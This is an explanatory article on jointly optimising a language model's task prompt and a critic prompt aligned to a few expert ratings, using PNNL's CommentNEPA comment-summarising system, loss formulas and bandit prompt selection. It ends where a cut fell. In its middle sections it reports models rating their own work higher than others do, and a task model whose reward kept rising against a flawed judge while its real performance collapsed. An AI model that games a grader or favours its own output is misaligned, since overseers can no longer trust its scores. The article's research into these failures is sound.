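# Optimising a language model's task and its expert-aligned critic together

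## The base task, the critique task and the expert

Concurrent optimisation of a base task and a critique task is a method for improving a system built on a language model, a program that produces text in answer to written instructions. The base task is the job the system exists to do. The critique task is to rate how well that job was done, and often the same model does both. A human expert also rates a few of the outputs. The method uses the expert's ratings to correct the critic, then uses the critic's ratings, which take little effort to produce in any number, to improve the base task. The phrase and the fullest design come from *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025), work done at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) for the US Department of Energy.

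Their application, CommentNEPA, deals with letters from the public about projects such as nuclear plants and solar developments. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to review the environmental effects of these projects. Experts read the letters, mark the passages that need a response and sort them by subject. PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a set of conference slides, estimates that this work takes about five minutes per comment and thousands of hours in all. One solar plan among the case studies drew 1,198 distinct letters.

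In CommentNEPA, a model first summarises a letter in one call. In a second call, it takes the letter and the summary, rates the summary with a whole number from 1 to 10, and explains the rating. An expert then rates a few of the summaries too.

The slides include a sample summary, of a letter from a Hawaiian wildlife official about rules on the accidental killing of migratory birds. It starts with the man's name and office, moves on to his background in conservation, and then gets to what he wants, such as a clear definition of "sufficiently avoid" and rigorous monitoring of projects. Suppose the critic gives this summary an 8 and praises its completeness. The expert gives it a 5, because the summary should distil the letter's concerns without regard to authorship and a good part of it is about who is writing. (The two ratings are invented. The instruction about authorship is in Raab and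 colleagues' design.)

Summarising the letter is the base task, and the model that does it is the task model. Rating the summary is the critique task, and the model that does it is the critic. Each model works under a prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every letter. A task prompt might include an instruction to leave out the correspondent's biography, and a critic prompt might include one to deduct points for it. A loss is a number that is lower when an output is better, so the critic's rating of 8 gives the summary a lower loss than the expert's 5 would. A prompt's loss is the average over many summaries produced with it, and optimisation is the search for prompts with a low loss. The critic has its own loss, which grows with the gap between its rating and the expert's. Agreement is how closely the critic's ratings match the expert's across all the outputs both have rated.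 Researchers measure it as a correlation, as the share of pairs that the critic and expert put in the same order, or as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance.

### Too few experts, and critics that nobody has corrected

Choosing the task prompt from the expert's ratings alone, without a critic, would take too much of the expert's time. A single rating is weak evidence about a prompt, since an easy letter will be summarised well even under mediocre instructions, and Raab and colleagues' system can generate new candidate prompts without limit. Even a modest search of 20 prompts, with 30 rated summaries each, requires 600 ratings. At five minutes apiece, these would take the expert 50 hours, more than a working week, for one of the pipeline's four stages. A critic could produce them with 600 model calls. Grading took even longer per item in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark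 of tasks from real occupations, where experts needed over an hour on average to grade one comparison between pieces of work.

A critic without expert correction often rates something other than what the expert cares about. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had a model judge patent drafts on five criteria, then asked a patent attorney to score 22 matched drafts on the same criteria. Overall, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72, but the model's averaged 1.85 points higher on a ten-point scale. Agreement varied by criterion. For the quality of the figures, the model's scores averaged 2.61 points higher than the attorney's but correlated with them at 0.83. For the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects, the average error was close to zero but the correlation was only 0.10.

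A critic that marks every draft two points too high can still guide optimisation, because it ranks the drafts correctly and that ranking decides which prompt is chosen. A critic whose average is right but whose scores don't correlate with the expert's is worse, because it gives the search no useful direction. The sample is small, with one attorney and 22 drafts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Revision guided by this same judge did raise the judge's scores, from 5.43 to 6.71 for the weaker drafting setup, but Koike-Akino and colleagues are right to warn that this does not establish that a professional would see any improvement.

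Other studies found similar results, though their figures vary widely. In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) started a critic from an empty prompt and compared it with the scoring methods of four benchmarks. The critic preferred the same output as the benchmark's method on 68 to 89 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The two lowest figures come from benchmarks for which they had selected hard pairs, in which superficial cues favoured the worse output. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies. Using one model for both tasks also introduces favouritism. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, found that a model scores its own finished project about 9 percentage points higher than other models score it.

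*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, provides a counterexample. Two of its three model judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, against 0.59). But those judges worked from detailed rubrics that already contained expert judgement, and they only had to decide whether each criterion was present in the answer. This suggests that a current model can often apply an expert's standard once given it, and that the main thing an untuned critic lacks is that standard. If so, it makes sense to tune the critic's prompt.

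### Three arrangements

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to use a critic, self-refinement. One model writes a draft, comments on it under a second prompt, and rewrites it under a third, for up to four rounds and with no training. Across seven tasks the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but it barely improved them in mathematics because the model could not find its own mistakes. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

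Those were the models of 2023. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) added that a model's bias towards its own text grows over rounds of self-refinement. Newer models still have the weakness, in a milder form. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems from 11 fields and found that most gained little from five turns of revising without feedback but a good deal from revising with it. In Alexander's experiment with seven models of autumn 2026, the writers other than Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74 per cent after two revisions without feedback and 78 per cent with a grader's comments, as marked by the other graders.

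Self-refinement also leaves nothing behind. The wildlife official's summary may improve, but the next letter meets the same prompts as before.

In optimisation against a fixed critic, the critic does not change, and its ratings decide which task prompt stays in use, so a gain carries over to every later letter. Gao and colleagues place most existing methods in this group, including GEPA and SkillOpt. GEPA has a model read records of past attempts along with the evaluator's comments and propose new prompts. SkillOpt makes small edits to a stored set of instructions and keeps an edit only if scores rise on examples held back for the purpose. The critic's mistakes do more harm here than in self-refinement because they end up in the standing instructions. Gao and colleagues also object that a critic that was good enough to catch a weak task model's obvious failures may not stay good enough as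 the model gets stronger, because a stronger model produces plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find.

In concurrent optimisation, the critic also changes during the same running process. CommentNEPA updates its choice of critic prompts when it receives an expert's rating, and its choice of task prompts when it receives the critic's ratings. DUET revises the critic in one round and the task agent in the next. Such a system can still include self-refinement. CommentNEPA critiques and redoes each summary several times, passes on the highest-rated version, and also uses every rating as evidence about the prompt that produced the rated version.

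### What Raab and colleagues claimed as new

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already paired a "base task" with a "critique task" and trained one model on both, mainly for summarisation. Each critique was a sentence or so pointing out a flaw, meant to help people judge summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. But the training used tens of thousands of human-written critiques, refinements and similar examples, which an agency with a few busy specialists does not have.

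Raab and colleagues claim as their contribution the tuning of the critique task so that its ratings agree with sparse human judgements. They acknowledge that self-critique already existed. They compare their approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a second model to produce answers that the first rates highly. In CommentNEPA, the critic takes the place of the first model. The difference is that the expert's ratings arrive a few at a time during ordinary review work, for instance after each batch of 100 letters, and the critic keeps changing while the system is in use.

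This seems fair as a claim about design, but it is still open as a claim about results because the published evaluation ran without any expert feedback. Its task prompts improved against a critic that no expert had corrected, so it tested the weaker arrangement. The PNNL publications list, with entries up to April 2026, still has the work as a preprint and shows no later evaluation of CommentNEPA. PNNL has not dropped the application area, and its *PermitAI* page offers a first review and sorting of public comments to support expert review, not replace it.

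### Prompts or weights

Improving a task means changing either the prompt or the model's weights, the billions of numerical values learned in training that determine how the model responds to any prompt. Saunders and colleagues changed the weights, as does a lot of later work on joint training. Raab and colleagues chose to change prompts for practical reasons.

The first concern was cost, because adjusting the weights of the most capable models is expensive even with methods that change only a small part of them, and CommentNEPA has several subtasks, each with its own critic. Many of the best models are also available only through an API, which lets a program send text and get text back, and some tuning methods need more access than that. One such method replaces the words of a prompt with strings of numbers fitted by training. It typically doesn't work with models behind an API, and people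 can't read the resulting prompt.

Having a readable prompt is very important here because a mishandled letter can lead to a lawsuit. CommentNEPA records every prompt, input and output in a database, so an expert who doubts a summary can look up the instructions behind it. If the task prompt has started causing the model to describe correspondents, the expert can probably find the sentence responsible, whereas a change to the model's weights would leave no such sentence to find. The drawback is that a prompt can only direct abilities the model already has.

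### Where the corrections come from

Whether prompts or weights are being optimised, the main difficulty is that each task supplies the other's training signal. In the example of the letter from Hawaii, if the critic favours summaries that introduce the correspondent, task prompts that produce such summaries get good ratings and are used more often, until most summaries begin with a name and a career. If the critic then learns from these outputs, as the critic in DUET does, it may start to rate summaries without a biography as defective, because its own error has shaped the outputs it learns from.

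Using one model for both tasks makes this harder to catch. Saunders and colleagues expected joint training to mean that the model can detect the same mistakes when critiquing as when answering. By the same reasoning, it would also miss the same mistakes in both tasks.

The expert's 5 breaks the circularity because it is the only number in the example that neither prompt helped produce. Systems without experts need another source of outside information. Gao and colleagues used no human judgements because of the cost. Instead, they had the model that rewrites the prompts check the critic's comments against the files and search the web for current practice, and they used a separate set of labelled examples to decide which versions to keep.

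An expert's rating can be wrong even though it comes from outside the loop. Experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another on 71 per cent of comparisons. One medical judge in the *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* review scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Specialists who sort public comments distinguish "lumpers", who mark long stretches of a letter as one comment, from "splitters", who divide the same text into several. A critic that learns from only a handful of ratings could easily pick up the preferences of whichever expert gave them, and pass those preferences on to the base task.

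## How expert ratings set the critic's loss, and the critic sets the task's

Raab and colleagues write each task as a function, a named piece of code with a declared type of input and output. For the critique task, the input is a letter with its summary, and the output has a text field for the explanation followed by a field for the rating from 1 to 10. The system sends this format to the model's API with the critic prompt, and the API restricts the model to answers in that format. The program can then read the rating directly instead of extracting it from free text.

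The published example has one rating, for brevity, but developers can add others. Using bounded whole numbers also keeps the self-critique loop finite, since a summary's rating can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 10. The explanation is mainly for the expert who audits the work.

A rating in the right format can still carry little information. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports on models that rated each response ten times. Even the most consistent models' ratings disagreed about a quarter of the time, and scores bunched near the top of the scale. The bunching depends on the model. When models graded solutions to mathematical problems from 1 to 10 in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10. A critic that rates nearly everything a 9 or 10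 gives nearly every task prompt the same loss, so the search has little basis for choosing among them.

### From two ratings to two losses

Raab and colleagues do not give a formula for turning a rating into a loss. One possible formula, used here for illustration, subtracts the rating from 10 and divides the result by 9, so a 10 becomes a loss of 0 and a 1 becomes a loss of 1. The critic's 8 for the Hawaiian summary then becomes a loss of 2/9 (0.222), and the expert's 5 becomes 5/9 (0.556).

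The critic's rating counts towards the task prompt, which gets a loss of 0.222 for this summary. The critic prompt gets a loss of its own, which Raab and colleagues define as the squared difference between the expert's loss and the critic's:

critic's loss = (0.556 − 0.222)² = 0.111

If no expert rates the summary, the task prompt still receives its loss of 0.222, but the critic prompt receives no loss. In a batch of 100 letters where the expert reviews five summaries, the task prompts would receive at least 100 new losses from the critic, while the critic prompts would receive losses only for critiques of those five summaries.

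Because the critic's loss squares the error, a prediction that is three points off has nine times the loss of one that is one point off. Squaring also means that the critic minimises its expected loss by predicting the expert's average rating for a given kind of summary. If experts would give such a summary a 5 half the time and a 9 the other half, the best prediction is 7, even though no expert would give that rating.

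Experts can also correct a summary without rating it. PNNL's slides list a planned feature that would infer feedback from manual edits. If the expert deleted the sentence about the official's background, the system would treat that as a complaint. This would save the expert some effort, but an edit has no score, so the developers would need another rule to convert it to a loss. It would also be unclear how serious the complaint was, because the expert might delete a sentence over a serious fault or as a matter of taste.

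### Tracing a rating back to a prompt

The losses are useful only if they are matched to the right prompts. Several task prompts and several critic prompts are in use at any time, and an expert may review a summary long after the model wrote it.

The program solves this with the same database that lets experts look up the instructions behind a summary. When a model finishes a summary, the program wraps it with a pointer to its database entry. The critique task takes the wrapped summary as input, so the critique's entry records which summary was critiqued and which critic prompt was used. These links form a graph of every call and what it depended on.

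Suppose task prompt 3 produced the Hawaiian summary and critic prompt 7 produced the critique. When the critic's rating of 8 comes back, the program follows the links from the critique to the summary and then to task prompt 3, and adds 0.222 to that prompt's record. When the expert, who doesn't need to know that either prompt exists, gives a 5, the program finds the critique of the same summary, computes 0.111, and adds it to critic prompt 7's record.

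The same links connect the stages of the pipeline. The second stage of CommentNEPA extracts the letter's concerns, using both the letter and its summary. If it misses the request for a definition of "sufficiently avoid", the extraction prompt may be at fault, or the summary may have left the request out. An expert can use the links to check which happened, but Raab and colleagues give no rule for dividing the loss between the two prompts and instead use a separate critic for each stage.

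### Critics with the same error and opposite advice

As with the patent drafts, the critic's ranking matters more than its exact scores, and squared error can be a poor measure of how well the critic ranks.

Suppose the expert's losses are 0.30 for task prompt A and 0.40 for task prompt B, so A is better. One critic gives 0.45 and 0.55, which are both too high by 0.15, but it still ranks A first. Another critic gives 0.45 and 0.25, which is 0.15 too high for A and 0.15 too low for B, so it ranks B first. Both critics have a mean squared error of 0.0225, so a search that compares critic prompts by this error scores them equally.

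A critic that gives 0.35 to both prompts cannot help choose between A and B, yet its mean squared error is only 0.0025, one-ninth that of the critic with the right order. A critic prompt that makes the model give every summary the expert's typical rating could therefore look quite good by this measure.

This is because mean squared error adds the square of the average gap between critic and expert to the variance of that gap across outputs. The squared average accounts for all of the harsh critic's 0.0225, while the variance accounts for all of the 0.0225 for the critic that reverses the order. If the same critic rates both prompts, only variation in the gap can change which one looks better.

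Correlation can also overstate how well a judge chooses between answers to the same query. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 user queries, and compared the ratings with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same query. Most of the variation in the ratings was between queries, some of which drew worse answers from every model, and much of the judge's agreement with the reference scores came from recognising those queries. When it had to pick the best of four answers, its choices achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

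A critic in CommentNEPA could lower its squared error in the same way, by learning that long, rambling letters get poor summaries. That would not help it pick the best of several drafts for one letter, which is one of the two uses CommentNEPA has for its ratings. The other use is comparing task prompts by their average loss over many letters. It is less affected by this problem because easy and hard letters should roughly balance out. Landesberg makes a similar exception for comparing whole models across many queries.

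### Ratings compared with pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Raab and colleagues use as their analogy, gives priority to the order of the answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a network called a reward model predicts people's preferences. It gives each answer a single score and learns from people's choices between two answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

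This formula applies to the three critics above if each score is the negative of the loss. The expert prefers A.

| Critic | Loss for A | Loss for B | Mean squared error | Pairwise loss | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh on both | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.644 | A |
| Same loss for both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.693 | neither |
| Reversed order | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.798 | B |

The pairwise loss ranks the three critics by usefulness, while squared error ranks the useless one first. But the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a critic that was even harsher on both prompts by the same amount would have the same loss.

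That would be a problem in CommentNEPA, which uses several critic prompts at once. If task prompt A gets most of its ratings from a lenient critic prompt and B from a harsh one, A will look better whether or not its summaries are better. Squared error pushes all the critic prompts towards the expert's scale, which makes their ratings comparable. The self-critique loop also needs an absolute rating, because it stops when a summary is good enough. A choice between two drafts can't show that, since both may be bad.

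The size of a difference in loss matters as well as its direction, because the rule for choosing prompts favours a prompt more strongly the lower its loss is relative to the others. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and one human rater scored 20 pairs of code samples for clarity, before and after a language model had cleaned them up. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but the model's gap between the raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Nobody had validated either set of scores, so the human may have understated the gap. A critic that exaggerated gaps would make the system commit to a prompt too early. Squared error would penalise the exaggeration, which a measure based only on rankings would miss.

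Raab and colleagues had good reasons to use absolute ratings, but it seems a mistake to score the critic by squared error alone. The expert's ratings already contain some comparisons. If the expert rates two drafts of the same summary a 5 and a 7, the system could also penalise critic prompts that score them in the wrong order. This would take no more of the expert's time than rating summaries of two different letters.

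The critic could also compare answers directly. Landesberg showed GPT-5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. It judged 4 per cent of pairs to be ties, whereas its separate ratings had tied on 60 per cent. Picking the better of two answers by comparison achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement, against 21 per cent with separate ratings. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures, and the advantage was less reliable with four answers to choose from. Still, a ten-point scale is likely to produce many ties among drafts of the same summary, and direct comparison could break them with little extra computation.

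The analogy with reward modelling is also loose because the critic improves through changes to its prompt, not its weights. A reward model's loss determines how to adjust each weight slightly after every batch of comparisons, but a prompt can't change by small numerical steps. In CommentNEPA, the squared error only ranks critic prompts that a model has already written, so the critic can improve only if one of those candidates is better than the prompts now in use. Because the model can already read a letter and judge a summary, a few ratings may be enough to choose between ten critic prompts, though they would be far too few to train a reward model from scratch.

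### Ten expert ratings among a thousand

An expert's rating can affect the task prompt directly as well as through the critic. In PNNL's slides, the task prompt should minimise the critic's loss plus the expert's loss. The formula has no weights, and the slides do not cover how to apply it when the critic has given many more ratings than the expert.

Suppose a task prompt has 1,000 ratings of 8 from the critic and 10 ratings of 5 from the expert. The simplest method, averaging all 1,010 losses equally, gives the prompt a loss of 0.226. Without the expert's ratings the loss would be 0.222, so the expert's ten judgements that the summaries are mediocre barely change it.

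The formula can also be read as averaging the critic's losses and the expert's losses separately, then adding the two averages. The total is then 0.778, and each expert rating counts as much as 100 ratings from the critic. This gives the expert real influence, but it also makes the result sensitive to chance. If one of the ten summaries had been of an easy letter and had earned a 9, the total would fall by 0.044. 400 of the critic's ratings would have to rise by a point to lower the total as much.

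Adding the averages also creates a problem for prompts that no expert has reviewed, which have only the critic's average. If the program treats the missing expert loss as zero, an unreviewed prompt with the same ratings from the critic has a total of 0.222 and looks far better than the reviewed one, so the system would favour prompts because no expert had reviewed them. Equal averaging has a milder form of this problem, since a prompt will look slightly worse if a strict expert happens to review it more often.

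Raab and colleagues (2025) do not specify how much weight to give an expert's rating relative to a critic's. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose this weight, and a reasonable one would start high enough for the first expert ratings to matter without letting any one of them dominate.

The expert's ratings probably matter more indirectly, through the critic. If the ten 5s lead the system to a critic prompt that gives biographical summaries a 6, every later summary of that kind gets a loss of 0.444. After another 1,000 ratings, all from the new critic, the task prompt's average loss would be about 0.333, and a task prompt that leaves out the biography would have a clear advantage. But the first 1,000 ratings of 8 would still hold the average down unless the system discarded them or had the new critic rate the old summaries again.

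### The explanation has no loss

The squared error depends only on the critic's rating, so it doesn't train the critic's explanation. Suppose a new critic prompt leads the model to give the Hawaiian summary a 5 and explain that it is too long. The expert also gave it a 5, so the critic's loss is zero, even though the expert objected to the biography, not the length. A model that revised the summary on this advice might cut the passage about monitoring and keep the biography.

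The explanation influences the rating somewhat because the model writes it first, so a critic prompt that produces sensible reasons may tend to produce better ratings. But the loss doesn't require sensible reasons, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that a judge's verdicts can improve while its reasons get worse. Most of this evidence comes from training a model's weights, with judges that choose between two answers, so it applies to CommentNEPA only by analogy.

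Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to write better critiques in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. They collected critiques from four models, had GPT-4 discard the flawed points and merge the rest, and trained a small model on the result. They then trained it further on pairs of better and worse critiques. The correlation between its ratings of answers and human ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and GPT-4's grade for its written critiques rose from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

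For the second step, Lan and colleagues kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led other models to write better revisions. Without this filter, the quality of the text fell to 4.8, but the correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.63, so checking the correlation alone would have missed the drop. GPT-4 helped make the training data and also graded the text, so the absolute grades should be read with some caution, but it graded both versions.

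More recently, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested training on verdicts alone. It broke human reviewers' comments into separate reasons and measured what share of them a judge also found. In one example, users wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human reviewer rejected one response because it left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected the same response, but partly because the other response used emojis and had the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading. It found none of the reviewer's four reasons, while the larger o3 found three.

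Training a judge only to pick the right answer lowered the share of human reasons it found from 0.25 to 0.21. The proportion of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. When Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, the share of human reasons found rose to 0.37, though on a kind of text the judge had not trained on, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. A model trained against this judge scored 69 on a standard creative writing benchmark, compared with 62 for one trained against the judge trained only on verdicts. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge's verdicts no longer followed from the reasons it wrote.

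Lai and colleagues found the same pattern. Training a judge on verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that rested on unsound reasons from 40 to 47 per cent. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent and cut that share to 29 per cent. They also trained the same task model against two existing judges with almost identical accuracy. The task model improved with one, but with the other, which gave unsound reasons much more often, its reward kept rising while its performance collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons from human reviews and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so "unsound" partly means "different from Gemini's reading". The collapse is stronger evidence because separate benchmarks measured it.

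*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains such results by noting that a judge with only two possible verdicts will often be right by luck. A rating from 1 to 10 is harder to guess exactly, but squared error penalises near misses only slightly. A critic that always answered 6 would have a loss of only 0.012 whenever the expert gave a 5 or a 7. Training the judge's reasons as well is difficult mainly because people have to write critiques for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a small set of human critiques to train a second model, also by squared error, to score the judge's critiques where no human had written one. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques throughout. Their method extends the idea of training a critic on a few expert ratings to evaluating the critic itself.

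As a simpler first step, CommentNEPA could have the critic and the expert each rate brevity, completeness and the absence of biographical detail separately. A critic that marked an output down for the wrong reason would then have a high loss on at least one of the three. The output format already allows this, and the expert would give three numbers instead of one, without writing anything. Raab and colleagues also mention that a model might later turn the explanations into suggestions for rewriting the prompt. Wrong reasons would do more damage in that case, because they would directly shape the new prompts.

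Another way to judge an explanation is to see what happens when the task model acts on it. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic trained this way in mathematics, where answers can be checked. With the task model left unchanged, the pair was 1.9 points more accurate than a model trained to correct itself. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) extends the idea to writing tasks that have no correct answer. The critic earns a reward only if it names a real weakness, the task model follows the advice, and that aspect of the text improves. Advice to shorten the Hawaiian summary would earn nothing if the fault lay in the biography. But in CommentNEPA, the critic itself would usually have to judge whether the revised summary is better.

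## How prompts for both tasks are chosen during use

A loss can only rank existing prompts, so CommentNEPA also needs a source of new prompts and a rule for choosing which prompt to use on the next letter. Raab and colleagues treat that choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payout rates, and learns only what the chosen machine pays on each pull. In CommentNEPA, each arm is a prompt, and each pull is one use of that prompt, which produces a loss instead of a payout. Using only the prompt with the best record risks missing a better one, but trying many others leads to more poor summaries.

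The usual measure of success is regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best prompt every time. If the best prompt has an average loss of 0.2, and 100 letters go to a prompt with an average of 0.5, those letters add 30 to the regret. Raab and colleagues chose this measure because every letter that goes to a bad prompt during the search takes up the time of experts, who have to correct the poor summary.

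*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes much other work that treats prompt choice as best-arm identification, in which only the quality of the final choice matters. A developer could test 20 prompts on 600 old letters, keep the best one and throw away the bad summaries without harm. This suits a search that ends before the system goes into use, but CommentNEPA searches while it works on real letters. Its regret is only an estimate of expert labour, because most of the losses come from the critic.

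### A model that writes prompts on demand

The developer declares a task's input and output types, along with a sentence or so describing the job. When the program needs a new prompt, it sends this declaration to a language model with fixed instructions to act as a "prompt engineer". The program can add context, such as a description of the solar plan that the letters are about. The model runs at a high temperature, which makes its output more random, so the same declaration produces a different prompt each time. The program gets critic prompts in the same way, using a separate declaration for the critique task.

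Raab and colleagues first tried showing the prompt writer past prompts with their ratings, but it often repeated the best one with no meaningful change, or copied parts of its own instructions into the new prompt. They now generate every prompt afresh from the declaration, without showing the prompt writer earlier prompts or their losses, so feedback influences which prompts stay in use but not what the next one contains. If a prompt succeeds because it includes an instruction to leave out the correspondent's biography, the next new prompt is no more likely to include that instruction.

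This judgement was about the models available in 2025 and may no longer hold. DUET, by Gao and colleagues, gives the model that revises prompts a full history of earlier versions and results, and improved both the task agent and the critic on all four benchmarks.

A middle course is to give the prompt writer more information but leave the choice to a separate procedure. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, show the writer summaries of the data and the program, along with examples of successful runs. Their optimiser, MIPRO, then fits a statistical model to the scores of different combinations of instructions and examples to decide which to test next. It beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven programs, by up to 13 per cent in accuracy. But it selects from a fixed set of proposals, so it cannot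 use the scores to improve them.

MIPRO takes its examples from runs that scored well, whereas the prompt writer in CommentNEPA makes up the examples in its prompts. CommentNEPA's database already contains real summaries with their ratings, so the program could give the writer a few that an expert had rated highly. Summaries that only the critic had rated highly would be riskier, since they could carry the critic's errors into the new prompts.

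A selection rule can do no better than the best prompt the writer produces. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that turns questions into database queries. Choosing among prompts alone gave lower regret, measured against the best of those prompts, than choosing among combinations of prompts and model weights. But it led to more failed queries, because the stronger candidates were all among the combinations. Low regret in CommentNEPA could likewise mean that the program had quickly found the best of a poor set of prompts.

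### One option for every untried prompt

Standard bandit methods begin by pulling each arm once, which is impossible when the supply of prompts is unlimited. Raab and colleagues instead add a single "exploration" option to the list of prompts already tried. Whenever the program selects this option, the prompt writer produces a new prompt, which the program uses and adds to the list. The exploration option stays available.

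The program chooses among the options at random, with better odds for those with lower losses. The rule is called Boltzmann exploration:

probability of option i = e^(−β × Lᵢ) / sum of e^(−β × Lⱼ) over all options j

Lᵢ is the average loss of prompt i so far, and β controls how strongly the rule favours low losses. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the rule increasingly picks the prompt with the lowest average loss. The exploration option has no past losses, so the rule assigns it the average of Lᵢ over the tried prompts.

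Suppose the program has tried three prompts, with average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The exploration option then has a loss of 0.5.

| Option | Loss | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Exploration | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.045 |

At β = 1 the expected loss on the next letter is 0.46, barely better than the 0.50 from choosing a prompt at random. At β = 10 it is 0.23, close to the best prompt's 0.20, but the program tries a new prompt only about once in 22 letters.

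The average is a sensible forecast of a new prompt's loss, since the same writer produces the new prompt and the old ones. It is a poor measure of the value of trying the prompt, because a good prompt can improve every later summary, while a bad one spoils only one. Suppose one new prompt in ten would lower the loss by 0.1 per letter compared with the current best, and the other nine would each add 0.3 on the letter used to try them. Finding the good prompt would add about 3 to the total loss and require enough ratings to recognise it, but using it would then reduce the total loss by 100 over the next 1,000 letters. With only five letters left, the search would not be worthwhile, yet the formula gives the same probability in both cases.

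The rule also limits how many prompts the program tries. With n prompts on the list, the exploration option's probability is at most 1/(n + 1), and it falls below that as β rises. Even at β = 0, the program would produce only about 13 prompts on average in 100 uses, and about 44 in 1,000.

### The same rule for critic prompts

Critic prompts are selected the same way, but a value of β that suits task prompts may be too low for them. On the scale used earlier, two task prompts whose summaries differ by two points have losses 0.222 apart, so at β = 10 the better one is about nine times as likely to be chosen. A critic prompt that is one point off has a squared error of 0.012, and one that is three points off has 0.111. These also differ by two points, but at the same β the better one is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, because squaring makes the gap between their losses smaller. Critic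 selection therefore stays closer to random unless it has its own, higher β.

Because experts review so few summaries, most new critic prompts will also finish a batch without a loss for the formula to use. One reasonable option is to give these prompts the average loss, as for the exploration option, until a rating arrives.

### The rare-letters demonstration

Raab and colleagues tested the selection rule on the small artificial task of counting the words in a sentence that contain "rare letters". The declaration did not define which letters were rare, so the prompt writer had to guess, much as it would have to guess an expert's unstated preferences. Each prompt got a loss of 0 when the count was right and 1 when it was wrong. Over 100 trials, β rose steadily from 0 to 1, the average loss fell, and the program used the better prompts more often. The most successful prompt told the model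 to treat uncommon letters as rare, "e.g., J, X, Q, Z".

This confirms that the mechanism works, but the test was easy for the prompt writer and tested the rule only weakly. Because β never exceeded 1, a prompt that was always right was at most 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as one that was always wrong. If one prompt in ten were perfect and the other nine always failed, the rule would choose the perfect one only 21 per cent of the time at the end of the run, and the expected loss would have fallen only from 0.90 to 0.78.

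The published account is also inconsistent about which letters count as rare. The main text lists Q, W, X and Z, while the caption under the winning prompt lists J, X, Q and Z. The sample sentence, "Pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs", has a count of four under either definition, so a prompt with the wrong definition could have earned a perfect score on it.

More importantly for concurrent optimisation, the losses were computed from a known answer. No critic rated the outputs and no critic prompts changed during the run, so the demonstration covers only choosing prompts for a single task with a reliable, unchanging loss.

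### How quickly to settle on a prompt

Raab and colleagues left finding a better schedule for β to later work. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) had already shown why this is difficult, even with a fixed number of arms whose reward distributions never change.

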